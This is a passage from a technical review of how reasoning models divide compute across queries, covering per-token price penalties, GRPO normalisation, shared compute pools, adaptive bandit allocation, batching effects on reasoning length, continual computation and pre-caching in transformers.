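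The formula does not apply a uniform price, because it penalises tokens only after a response reaches B. Liu and colleagues first tried penalising every token, but this drove the model towards extremely short responses. They prove that leaving tokens below the budget unpenalised reduces the achievable reward by at most B/Lₘₐₓ, where Lₘₐₓ is the longest response allowed. In one of their runs, B was 2,000 tokens and Lₘₐₓ was about 4,000, so the bound permits a loss of about half the maximum reward and is too loose to be informative about actual performance.

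The measured results were much better. On four mathematics benchmarks, the method cut the average response of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while average accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. The trained model still used far more tokens on harder problems, averaging 3,976 on the AIME competition and 1,556 on MATH. With one average budget, the model thus put different amounts of effort into different queries, as it should when the same price applies to all of them.

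A long response to one question can raise the batch's average length, which raises λ and so increases the token penalty in every question's reward at the next step. But the model is not rewarded for keeping λ low, because Liu and colleagues hold λ constant during each model update and change it by a separate rule. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) uses a similar rule for comparison in models that answer questions about videos, with one λ that follows the average length of the whole batch. Only selecting models by their results over many training steps could reward them for influencing λ, which ordinary gradient updates do not do.

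A shared constraint can still produce behaviour that users don't want. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train agents that are told their budget at the start of each task. They point out that if developers apply one average limit across all budgets, an agent can exceed a tight budget and compensate by using less than a generous one allows. A user who set a tight budget would not benefit from the agent using less on someone else's task.

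In two of the methods they test, Lamb and colleagues therefore learn a separate price for each budget. The price rises when agents exceed that budget too often. Caution on one task can still offset overspending on another, but only if both have the same budget. The agent faces the same price on both tasks and overspends where the extra chance of success is worth the penalty, rather than saving on one task in order to spend on the next.

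### When the controller cannot tell queries apart

So far the controller has been able to give each query its own budget. Suppose 90% of queries belong to a common type, with a 0.90 chance of a correct answer at one unit and 0.92 at four. The other 10% belong to a rare type, with chances of 0.30 and 0.80. At λ = 0.05, one unit is better for the common type, with a net value of 0.85 against 0.72 for four. Four units are better for the rare type, with a net value of 0.60 against 0.25 for one.

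A controller that cannot distinguish the types has to treat them alike. Using one unit per query gives an average net value of 0.79, and using four gives 0.708, so it learns to use one. Each rare query then loses 0.35. Averaged over all queries, the loss is only 0.035, which developers can easily miss if they look only at overall performance.

How the controller treats a query now depends on what else was in the training data. If the rare type made up more than about 27% of queries, the same controller would give every query four units. Here, given what the controller can observe, each query has a 90% chance of being the common type, so one unit is the best choice for it even if no other query ever arrives. A common query gains nothing when a rare one gets too little compute, so this is not a trade that benefits common queries at the expense of rare ones.

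Solving this problem requires better information, not a larger network or more training on the same inputs. In other cases the inputs contain enough information to distinguish the types, but the network doesn't use it. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that learn statistical prediction from many artificial datasets, and divides their errors into three parts. Estimation error comes from having too few training examples, and should shrink in proportion as their number grows. Approximation error comes from the limits of what the network can represent, and only a richer class of networks reduces it. Optimisation error occurs when training doesn't find the best available weights, and a larger model or longer training may not reduce it.

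Psychologists have used limited capacity to explain human mistakes. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, start from conflicting findings about how people judge probabilities. Some studies find that people give too little weight to base rates (how common something was to begin with), and others find too little weight given to new evidence. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) explains how amortisation could produce both errors. A learned inference system with limited capacity has to concentrate it on the situations it meets most often. People who repeatedly saw problems with informative evidence and uninformative base rates learned to ignore the base rates, and then made mistakes when base rates mattered. People trained on the reverse pattern made the opposite mistakes.

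Statistical networks also lose some accuracy when they handle a wider range of tasks, though the loss can be modest. *CogFormer* (2026) trained single networks to estimate the parameters of many related models of human cognition. Their errors were within about 15% of those of a network trained for one model, and more training data narrowed the gap. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports a similar gap between a network that answers many kinds of statistical query and networks that answer only one kind. With the least training data, the general network was less accurate than competing methods on several tasks, and it improved the most as the data grew. Neither system controls inference, so the losses may be larger or smaller in one that does.

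Zhai and colleagues' comparison of five classifiers gives more direct evidence. All five received the same 16 features of each question. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network assigned one response to almost every question, and their accuracy was about 0.48. The other two, both based on decision trees, assigned about 2.2 responses per question on average and reached 0.53. The features therefore contained useful information that the first three classifiers did not use. Much like the controller in the example, those three gave almost every question the budget that suited the majority.

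Developers can also avoid some compromises by training separate models. According to Lamb and colleagues, the makers of the language model Kimi K3 trained an expert model for each level of effort, then trained one model to imitate them all.

### What group and batch normalisation change

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the method that Wen and colleagues used for MetaCtrl, GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Other versions divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of questions, or skip the division.

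Subtracting the average is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that it is equivalent to comparing each attempt with the average of the others, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G for groups of size G. Lamb and colleagues derive the same factor for agents with budgets. Because the attempts are independent, the terms that link one attempt to another's reward cancel, as they do between queries.

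Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective. Bay and Yearick explain that, with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO then maximises the average of 2·arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p. This gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. A small improvement on a question with a 5% success rate counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one with a 50% rate. With groups of eight, Bay and Yearick's figures imply a ratio of only about 1.3, because two-thirds of the groups for the harder question contain no correct attempt and so provide no training signal. On Big-Math, a collection of more than 215,000 problems, they calculate that the division raises the share of the training signal from questions with the most extreme success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%.

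*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that when training uses only groups with both right and wrong attempts, the method also underestimates the advantage of a correct answer to a very hard question and overestimates it for a very easy one. This is compatible with Bay and Yearick's result because theirs averages over all groups, including those where all attempts succeed or all fail.

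In each of these cases the objective is still a sum with one separate term per query, but the weights on the terms can change what a limited controller does. If training counted each rare query about 3.4 times as much as a common one, a controller that cannot tell the two types apart would switch from using one unit on every query to using four. The objective would still not reward it for using its action on one query to improve the result on another.

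When the reward includes a penalty for compute, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also distort the penalty's weight. Suppose eight attempts at a question are all correct and one is slightly shorter. The rewards differ only by a small saving in compute, but the division enlarges this difference to a standard size. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in a group of eight, a single attempt with a slightly higher reward receives an advantage of 2.47 and the others receive −0.35, however small the difference is. The advantages would be the same if one attempt were right and seven were wrong.

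With groups of two, the distortion can reverse the controller's choice. Suppose query B from the three-query example gets one attempt at one unit and another at four. The longer attempt earns the higher reward only when it is right and the shorter one is wrong, which happens with probability 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. Otherwise the shorter attempt earns more, including when both are right, because it uses fewer units. Dividing by the standard deviation of two rewards keeps only the sign of their difference, so training favours one unit, even though four units have the higher expected reward at λ = 0.05 (0.60 versus 0.45). The distortion fades in large groups, where the standard deviation varies less from one group to the next. In small groups it can in effect give each query its own price, though that price does not depend on any other query.

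Length penalties can also depend on comparisons between attempts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with rewards of this kind, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. In a group of K attempts, GRPO encourages each attempt according to its own reward minus 1/(K − 1) times its effect on the total reward of the others. Training therefore favours an attempt that lowers the others' rewards. All the attempts in a group answer the same query, so they don't compete with attempts at other queries.

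The simplest relative penalty subtracts λ from the reward for each token by which an attempt exceeds the group's average length. GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward, so the average length cancels out and the effect is the same as subtracting λ for every token. A bonus for the shortest correct attempt is the same whether that attempt is one token shorter than the rest or a thousand, so the effective penalty per token depends on how much the lengths vary on that question. Lamb and colleagues describe two penalties in current use that don't compare attempts. The one from the training method DAPO grows steadily as a response nears its maximum length, and the one in Kimi K3 is a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget.

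Batch normalisation divides every advantage by the batch's standard deviation, so other queries affect the size of each query's update. If rewards vary widely on the other queries, the update for this one becomes smaller. The relative weights of the queries within the batch stay the same, and so does the balance between accuracy and compute on each query. A single response can also slightly change the standard deviation, and therefore the size of every other update, but its reward does not reflect this, and the effect shrinks as the batch grows.

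The choice of normalisation may matter little in practice. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by a small batch's standard deviation, and not dividing at all. The three versions did not differ significantly in test performance or in how quickly responses grew longer during training.

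## Queries that share a pool of compute

A fixed penalty λ on compute lets the controller optimise each query separately because the operator limits only the average compute per query. In some other systems, every answer uses up part of a fixed stock of compute, and the controller has access to the amount left. The best amount of compute to use on one query then depends on which queries are expected later.

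### A balance that runs down

Suppose five units of compute must serve two queries, one after the other. The controller can see the first query but knows only that the second is equally likely to be hard or easy. The chances of a correct answer are as follows.

| Query | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Second, if hard | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Second, if easy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

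If the controller uses four units on the first query, one is left for the second, which then has an average chance of 0.575, for a total of 1.375 expected correct answers. Using two units on the first query gives 1.33, and using one gives 0.50 + 0.935 = 1.435. The best policy therefore uses one unit on the first query, even though four would raise its chance by 0.30, and saves the rest for a query that has not arrived yet and may turn out to be easy. If the first query were the only one, the controller would use four units.

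For a longer stream, let Vₜ(b) be the expected number of correct answers from query t onwards when b units remain. If xₜ is the current query and c is the amount to spend on it, then

Vₜ(b) = E[ max { Acc(xₜ, c) + Vₜ₊₁(b − c) } ]

where max picks the best affordable c. The balance b is now part of the state, and the value no longer ends with the current answer. Spending c units has a hidden charge of Vₜ₊₁(b) − Vₜ₊₁(b − c), which is the number of correct answers that later queries can expect to lose. In the example, raising the first query's budget from one unit to four lowers the second query's chance by 0.36, or 0.12 per unit, and raises the first's by only 0.10 per unit. With eight units in the pool, the same increase would take nothing from the second query.

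The charge also depends on the forecast. Giving the first query one unit is best only if the probability that the second is hard exceeds about 41%. A controller that knew the second query's type in advance would give the first query four units when the second was easy and one when it was hard, averaging 1.575 correct answers. A perfect forecast adds 0.14 correct answers on average, more than the difference between the best and worst choices without one.

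If the controller has all the queries at the start, it doesn't need to forecast arrivals. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), several standard methods can solve this version of the problem, including a penalty on each unit of compute, but they need reliable estimates of how much each budget helps each query.

When questions arrive in a stream, a controller can revise its allocation as they arrive. In *PETS* (2026), each time a question arrives, the controller divides the remaining budget by the number of questions still to come, then recalculates how much each kind of question should get at that average. Total compute use can never exceed the pool, and if early questions use a lot, later ones get smaller budgets.

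Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *ATEST*, tested two controllers on 500 questions that shared one energy allowance. The questions ran on a single graphics processor while other jobs made it steadily busier. Generating four solutions to the same question used up to 4.1 times as much energy when the processor was busy as when it was idle. Each question could use at most an equal share of the remaining energy, and the controller refused to answer if it predicted that even one solution would exceed that share.

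The first controller relied on measurements taken before the run, and the second updated its cost estimates after every step. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, when the processor was idle, the first used 124 joules per question and got 68% right, while the second used 61 joules and got 60% right. In the busiest phase, the first refused 42.4% of the questions and got only 44% right, while the second refused none and still got 60% right.

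Early energy use was only part of the cause. The first controller also overestimated how much energy it would need, and on another benchmark it refused 23 questions while leaving 21% of its energy unused. But the GSM8K figures suggest that saving energy for the busiest phase would have improved accuracy. The first controller's extra energy in the idle phase gained about 0.13 percentage points of accuracy per joule, while the second controller's single solutions in the busiest phase gained about 0.34. Over the whole run, the difference in accuracy was small (60.0% against 62.6%) and within the margin of error.

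The better controller didn't forecast the rising load either. It required a fixed minimum gain per joule, so it cut back when each joule produced less gain. In a separate test, Kashaniyan and Jannesari gave it ample energy and a constant reading of its remaining energy, and it still adjusted its effort to the load. Much of what looks like saving energy for later questions can therefore come from applying the same minimum gain per joule to every question and measuring energy use accurately.

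### Moving effort between queries as results arrive

In *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (June 2025), Zuo and Zhu treat dividing one compute budget among a set of queries as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses which of several options to try and sees only the results of the ones it tries. Each query is an option, and trying it means generating one more response, which a scoring program then rates.

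Their basic algorithm keeps a list of open queries and, in each round, generates a response to each one. It saves the best-scoring response so far for each query and closes the query once a response reaches a set score. It stops when it runs out of open queries or compute. For reasoning models, it can work without the scorer by closing a query once more than half of its responses agree.

Suppose each response to query x is correct with probability Δₓ, and the scorer always recognises a correct answer. The query then needs 1/Δₓ attempts on average. A method that gives every query the same budget must give each one enough for the hardest, so for n queries it needs compute proportional to n times the largest 1/Δₓ. The adaptive algorithm needs only the sum of the 1/Δₓ. If ten queries have success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, these quantities are 100 and about 29. Zuo and Zhu prove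 that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can succeed with less than the sum.

In the experiments, the improvement depended on how well the system could identify a correct answer. With the model Llama-3.1-8B and an average of eight responses per problem, the adaptive method raised the share of MATH-500 competition problems with at least one correct response by 11.1 percentage points over uniform allocation. Uniform allocation needed 3.93 times as much compute to match this. When the system had to select one final answer using a learned scorer, the gain was only 1.4 points, at an average of sixteen responses. The method works better on programming problems, with gains of up to 11.2 points, because running the code shows whether it is correct. On the AIME competition, accuracy rose by 3.3 points, equivalent to one of its thirty problems.

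The basic algorithm handles hopeless queries poorly because it never closes them. On problems that a small model had failed in sixteen attempts, it did little better than uniform allocation. A variant that favours queries with more varied responses did much better. On problems that the model couldn't solve in 500 attempts, it often gave incomplete or badly formatted responses. These varied little, so the variant spent less on those problems.

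The algorithm moves compute from easy queries to hard ones, but its basic form hardly compares them. It stops working on a query once it has a good enough answer, and other queries matter only because they may use up the pool first. The variant that looks for varied responses does compare queries when choosing where to use compute next. Zuo and Zhu also tested a version for queries that arrive one at a time, with a cap on the number of responses per query. It did about as well as the version that had all the queries from the start, although it did not forecast later ones.

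### Time as the pool

Time can play the same role as a stock of compute. A person who works through a long series of timed questions can always start another, so a slow answer delays all the later ones. *Performance-gated deliberation*, a theory of when to stop weighing evidence, judges a strategy by its long-run reward rate

ρ = lim (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / (T₁ + … + Tₖ)

where Rₖ is the reward from trial k, Tₖ is how long the trial takes, and lim means the value that the ratio approaches as the number of trials grows.

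Suppose a quick answer takes 5 seconds and is right 70% of the time, a careful one takes 15 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next question appears 5 seconds after each answer. Quick answering produces 0.070 correct answers per second and careful answering produces 0.045, so quick answering is better. If the wait between questions is 60 seconds, careful answering produces 0.0120 per second and quick answering only 0.0108. The two strategies are equally good when the wait is 30 seconds. The questions are the same in each case, but the time spent on a careful answer could produce more correct answers elsewhere when the next question comes sooner.

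*Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy* uses a model of how soon people begin an action, which involves a trade-off similar to deciding how long to think. Acting after a delay of τ takes effort C/τ, because faster action is harder, and forgoes a reward of ρτ, where ρ is the reward rate. The total is smallest at τ = √(C/ρ), so a fourfold rise in the reward rate halves the best delay.

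In a steady stream, this turns rationing back into a common penalty on compute. Once ρ is known, the best strategy maximises R − ρT on each trial separately, with ρ taking the place of λ. The pool never empties, so the controller doesn't need to track how much compute is left. But the penalty now depends on how much the other trials are worth and how quickly they arrive. The argument also assumes that the choice on one trial does not change the trials that follow. If it could, a controller that maximised the long-run rate would have an incentive to improve them.

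The price also depends partly on the controller's own choices. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds and earns 10 points, other activities earn 0.5 points per second, and the task turns up once for every 30 seconds spent on those activities. Ten seconds of other activities would earn 5 points, which is the opportunity cost. But always accepting the task raises the overall rate to 25 points in 40 seconds, or 0.625 per second, and at that rate ten seconds are worth 6.25 points. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* calls the additional 1.25 points the apportionment cost, because it arises from how time is divided between the task and everything else.

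Some evidence suggests that people and animals follow such rules. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* cites several studies in which they balance the accuracy of a decision against the time it takes, and two that challenge this view.

### Rationing that nobody specified

In all these methods, people write the rule that divides the effort. Language models can also change how much they reason when several questions arrive together, without being told to. *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on prompts containing one, five, ten or fifteen questions. The test used 100 questions from each of 13 benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to extracting facts from text.

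With fifteen questions in a prompt, average reasoning per question fell from about 2,950 tokens to 710, and average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. Three-quarters of o1's reduction came from going from one question to five. On MATH problems, o1's reasoning fell from 9,816 tokens to 2,184, while its accuracy rose from 88% to 91%. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, its reasoning fell from 7,560 tokens to 1,314, and its accuracy rose from 79% to 82%.

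Asking for brevity worked much less well than batching. When Srivastava and colleagues told o1 to use no more than 100 reasoning tokens on an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24, it used only 17% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 96% to 45%. Giving it puzzles in batches of fifteen cut its reasoning by 90% and left accuracy at 96%.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from questions that the model gets wrong when it answers them alone. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to join the last letters of five names. It found the right answer early but kept checking it until the request timed out, which counted as a wrong answer. When the question was batched with similar ones, the model answered it correctly. Removing such needless checking improves the result on the question itself, so the model doesn't sacrifice accuracy on that question to help the others.

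Srivastava and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which they tested. First, the model may keep each answer short because it has to fit many into one response. Second, a concise first answer may set a pattern that the model copies in later ones. Third, the presence of other questions may suggest to the model, rightly or wrongly, that no single one needs exhaustive work. Only the first explanation involves anything like a shared pool.

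The experiments cannot easily separate these explanations because every batch came from a single benchmark. A controller that rations well should shift tokens to a hard question when the others in the batch are easy, but it has little opportunity to do so when the questions are similar. Similar questions also let the model reuse a method or answer format, which could save tokens without any rationing. Srivastava and colleagues do report that in a batch of five Game of 24 puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "wait" only once, on the hardest puzzle, compared with 21 times when it solved the five separately. This suggests rationing, but it is a single example.

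Accuracy falls more when the questions sharing a prompt are harder. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on seven benchmarks with several questions per prompt. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, but it fell from 97.0% to 92.1% on MATH-500 and from 81.7% to 52.5% on the 2024 AIME problems, where 52.5% is an average over prompts with two to five questions. The other experiments found no loss, but they averaged over mostly easier tasks, and their result does not hold for difficult mathematics.

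Running out of output tokens explains only some of this fall. Pan and colleagues found that raising the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions or made reasoning mistakes, even in responses well below the limit. The models generally answered questions near the start of a prompt more accurately than later ones.

A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used so many tokens on the first question that it left too few for the rest, which is the opposite of the best policy in the two-query example. Models that handled several questions better used fewer tokens on the first, and they also did better when the easy questions came before the hard ones. This is some evidence that they ration tokens usefully, but a model that is concise on every question would show much the same pattern.

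Models do poorly when they have to ration tokens explicitly. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Dipta, 2026) gave 20 models sets of about 30 problems and a budget of half the tokens the model had previously used on the whole set. Before solving anything, each model had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. A score of 0 matches a random order, and 1 matches a planner that knows in advance which problems the model will solve and how many tokens each will take.

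The plans averaged 0.10 when the token amounts were only advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. The binding test was stricter than the random baseline, which did not have to predict any token amounts. Even so, the main problem was poor forecasting. Al Nazi and Dipta kept the choice and order of problems but replaced each amount with the true requirement plus 20%, which recovered 89% of the difference between the two scores. Dividing the budget equally recovered 57%. The models therefore did not forecast token needs well enough to ration the budget, and whatever shortens their reasoning in a batch probably does not involve an explicit plan for the pool.

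### Training the habit into single answers

*DRQA* (Yan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried to make models reason as concisely on a single question as they do in a batch. The researchers first confirmed that batching shortens reasoning, using 500 mathematics questions. With two questions per prompt instead of one, DeepSeek-R1's average output per question fell from 5,640 tokens to 4,035, and two other models' outputs fell by similar proportions.

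Their first method trained Qwen3-8B by imitation. They collected DeepSeek-R1's answers to batches of questions, separated the answers, and trained Qwen3-8B to produce the same short answers to single questions. Results on difficult problems got worse as the batches got larger.

| Source of training answers | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens per AIME answer | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens per GSM8K answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
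| No such training | 74.67% | 15,468 | 95.67% | 1,879 |
| Batches of two | 57.33% | 11,101 | 96.67% | 576 |
| Batches of three | 26.00% | 5,685 | 93.33% | 437 |
| Batches of five | 9.33% | 2,487 | 93.33% | 337 |

The model lost little on easy arithmetic, but on AIME it answered briefly even when the problem needed long reasoning. It had learned the length and style of the batch answers without learning when they were appropriate. Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites an existing ability.

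Their second method, DRQA proper, uses reinforcement learning to train the model to judge reasoning, rather than rewarding it for solving problems briefly. The model reads a question with a finished chain of reasoning and decides whether the reasoning is wrong, correct but longer than necessary, or correct and concise. A correct chain is labelled too long if DeepSeek-R1 produced it from a single-question prompt, and concise if it came from a batch. Training uses more than 50,000 such examples and rewards the model for choosing the right label. Yan and colleagues then test whether the preference for concise reasoning carries over to the model's own answers.

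DRQA raised accuracy and shortened output on two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Across six benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 53.95% to 55.69% while its output shrank by 32.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.01% to 70.24% and its output shrank by 29.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the smaller model's accuracy almost as much, to 55.66%, but raised the larger model's only to 69.44%, about a third of DRQA's gain. It shortened their output by only 3.3% and 12.8%, so DRQA's clearest advantage is the saving in tokens.

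These results are not directly comparable with the drop to 9.33%, because the base models differ and the main DRQA results use batches of two. Yan and colleagues tried both methods on the 7-billion-parameter model, which allows a fairer comparison. Imitation lowered its AIME 2024 accuracy from 53.33% to 44.67%, while DRQA raised it to 54.67%. When DRQA used training data from batches of five, accuracy fell to 49.33%. Reinforcement learning thus avoids most of the damage, but the preference for brevity still reduces accuracy when it comes from large batches.

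Unlike the previous two methods, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the model itself under a shared budget. In training, the model solves three problems in one response of at most 5,120 tokens. The reward depends on the share of problems it answers correctly and on whether it uses the required format. Nothing penalises length directly, but a long first solution can leave too few tokens to finish the third.

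When each query is a separate episode, as in the policy-gradient argument of the previous section, work on one earns no credit or blame on another. Here the three problems form one episode, so it does. The same team's *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the effect on the expected accuracy reward of adding more reasoning to problem i:

(1/N) · ( Δpᵢ − Σ pₖ )

N is the number of problems, Δpᵢ is how much the extra reasoning raises the chance of solving problem i, and the sum adds the chances of solving the problems that no longer fit. Suppose there are three problems, and a further check raises the chance of solving the first by 0.10. If the check crowds out the third problem, which had a 0.40 chance of being solved, the expected reward falls by 0.10. If it crowds out nothing, the expected reward rises by about 0.03. The objective therefore involves the same trade-off as the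 two-query example, except that the model can read all the problems at the start.

Training on this objective improved performance under a shared load. On the AMC competition, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 85.0% on single problems to 22.5% with five at once. After training, it fell from 87.5% to 50.0%. The trained models also used shorter reasoning on single problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens across five benchmarks, with higher accuracy on three and lower accuracy on two. A 4-billion-parameter model used 16% to 32% fewer tokens and was more accurate on all five, although its largest gain, 13.3 points on AIME 2025, amounts to four problems.

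The trained models save tokens even on a single problem, when no other problem needs them. This would be hard to explain if they worked out the value of the remaining pool each time. More likely, training under a shared cap taught them a generally more concise way of reasoning, which they still use when problems no longer compete for tokens. The same may be true of DRQA, where one model learned from the effects of a shared prompt on another. The AIME results of the imitation method show how much accuracy can fall when a model saves tokens out of habit.

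None of this is evidence of investment. The batch prompts contain all the questions before the model writes its first token, so a short answer to one can leave room for another but cannot change which questions follow. Where accuracy stays the same, shortening the answer loses nothing. When a model saves tokens on a lone question, those tokens don't benefit anything later.

The shared-cap training comes closest to rewarding work on one problem that helps with later ones. Its reward covers the whole response, and the model can read its earlier solutions while it works on later problems. If spelling out a general method in the first solution helped with the third, training would give the first solution credit for both. Yang, Ma and colleagues group problems to balance difficulty rather than to put related ones together, so the model probably has few such opportunities.

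## Work done now for later queries

A shared pool passes only leftover compute from one query to the next, but many systems also pass on results. A chat model can read its earlier answers when the next question arrives, and a coding agent may keep notes in a file for days. Work done for one query can then improve the answer to a later one, so the controller can use extra compute on one query to help with later ones. Whether it learns to do this in training depends largely on whether the later improvement counts towards the score for the earlier work.

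### Using idle time

Metareasoning took up this possibility in the 1990s. Horvitz (1997), in *Models of Continual Computation*, proposed that computers should use the idle time between problems to work on the ones they expect next. A longer paper, Horvitz's *Principles and applications of continual computation* (2001), develops the theory. Suppose that problem i arrives next with probability pᵢ and takes tᵢ seconds to solve, and that the system has already spent sᵢ seconds on it. The expected delay is then

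Σᵢ pᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ)

Each second of preparation on problem i shortens the expected delay by pᵢ seconds, where pᵢ is the problem's probability, however long the problem is. The system should therefore solve the most likely problem first, then move to the next most likely. For example, suppose problem A has a probability of 0.6 and takes eight seconds, while problem B has a probability of 0.3 and takes two. Spending four idle seconds on A saves 2.4 seconds on average. Solving B first and spending the other two seconds on A saves only 1.8. When delay is more harmful on some problems than on others, Horvitz multiplies each problem's probability by the harm from a second's delay.

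Work done in idle time takes nothing from the current query, which already has its answer, so it is not investment in the strict sense. Horvitz also considers stopping work on the current problem early to leave more time for preparation, which is worthwhile when the expected gain on later problems exceeds the loss on the current one. Suppose three more seconds would raise the value of the current answer by 0.04, while each second of preparation would raise the expected value of the next answer by 0.02. The system should stop now, because it would lose 0.04 on the current answer and gain 0.06 on the next. If there will be enough idle time to prepare for every likely problem anyway, stopping early gains nothing.

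This rule is a limited kind of investment. Horvitz treats the probabilities of future problems as given, so the system benefits from preparing for the next question but has no reason to influence what that question will be. In *Investigations of Continual Computation*, Shahaf and Horvitz later added subtasks that several problems share, so one piece of preparation can help with all of them.

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Before any question arrives, a model is prompted to study a stored context, such as a document or a code repository, and rewrite it with inferences that may be useful later. The model then answers questions from the rewritten context using fewer tokens. On mathematics problems split into background information and a question, models needed only about a fifth as many tokens at answer time to reach the same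 accuracy. Preparation helped more when the question was easy to predict from the background. OpenAI's o1 gained little, and with the largest answer-time token budgets on the easier problems, models did slightly better without preparation. Lin, Snell and colleagues suspect that the rewritten context contained distracting material.

When each context had ten questions, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. This figure counts a token at answer time as ten times as expensive as a preparation token, because fast responses cost more to provide. The saving depends heavily on this weighting. Suppose preparation takes 10,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 500 tokens to 100. At ten to one, preparation lowers the total cost from the third question onwards, but if all tokens cost the same, it only breaks even at the twenty-fifth. In either case, the operator decides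 to prepare, and the model does so because it is prompted to.

### How later errors shape earlier computation

Training can also lead a model to prepare when nobody has told it to. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied how this happens within a single text. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation at each position in a text to predict the next token. It keeps the internal results, called hidden states, and later positions can read them through a mechanism called attention. Training adds up the prediction errors, or losses, at all n positions:

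L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

The computation at position i affects its own loss, ℓᵢ. It also affects the loss at every later position j, because position j can read what position i stored. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is therefore a double sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ

where ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ is the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the weights as position i uses them. For separate queries without a memory, the terms linking one query's action to another's reward were all zero. Here the terms with j greater than i are generally not zero, so an error late in the text can change how the model processes the beginning.

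Researchers already knew that they could partly predict later tokens from a model's hidden states. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. Only pre-caching can make the model predict the next token less accurately in order to predict later ones better.

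Wu and colleagues separate them with myopic training, which removes the terms with j greater than i. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but their errors no longer change how the model produces those states. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. A large gap means good predictions depend on pre-caching.

They first built a task that makes pre-caching valuable. At each position the model sees a random number xₙ and a random switch. Usually it only has to repeat xₙ, but with probability p it must instead give

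sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The sine of 10xₙ is never part of the answer at position n. A two-layer network can still do well by computing each sine as its number arrives, storing it, and adding up the stored values when it needs them. If it doesn't store them, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once.

With p at 0.01, the ordinary model had a normalised loss of 0.096 and the myopic model 1.10. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26, so the myopic model had learned very little. About 90% of the sines are never needed at this setting (0.99^10 is the chance that none of the next ten positions calls for one), but the ordinary model still calculated and stored them. Ordinary training can therefore produce work that doesn't help at the current position and usually doesn't help at later ones either.

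### How much preparation happens in ordinary text

The gap was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on short passages of web text. The average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model typically gave the actual next token about 11% less probability. A model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context. This favours breadcrumbs as the main explanation.

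The gap measures how much preparation helps overall, but investment also requires sacrificing some accuracy on the current token. Wu and colleagues estimated this sacrifice by training a second model to predict only the current token from the ordinary model's hidden states. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. By this estimate, the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

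Larger models appear to prepare more. In the Pythia series, which ranges from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size and was no longer negligible in the largest model. This comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2, because Wu and colleagues started both versions from Pythia models that had already had ordinary training. The largest Pythia model they tested is also small by current standards.

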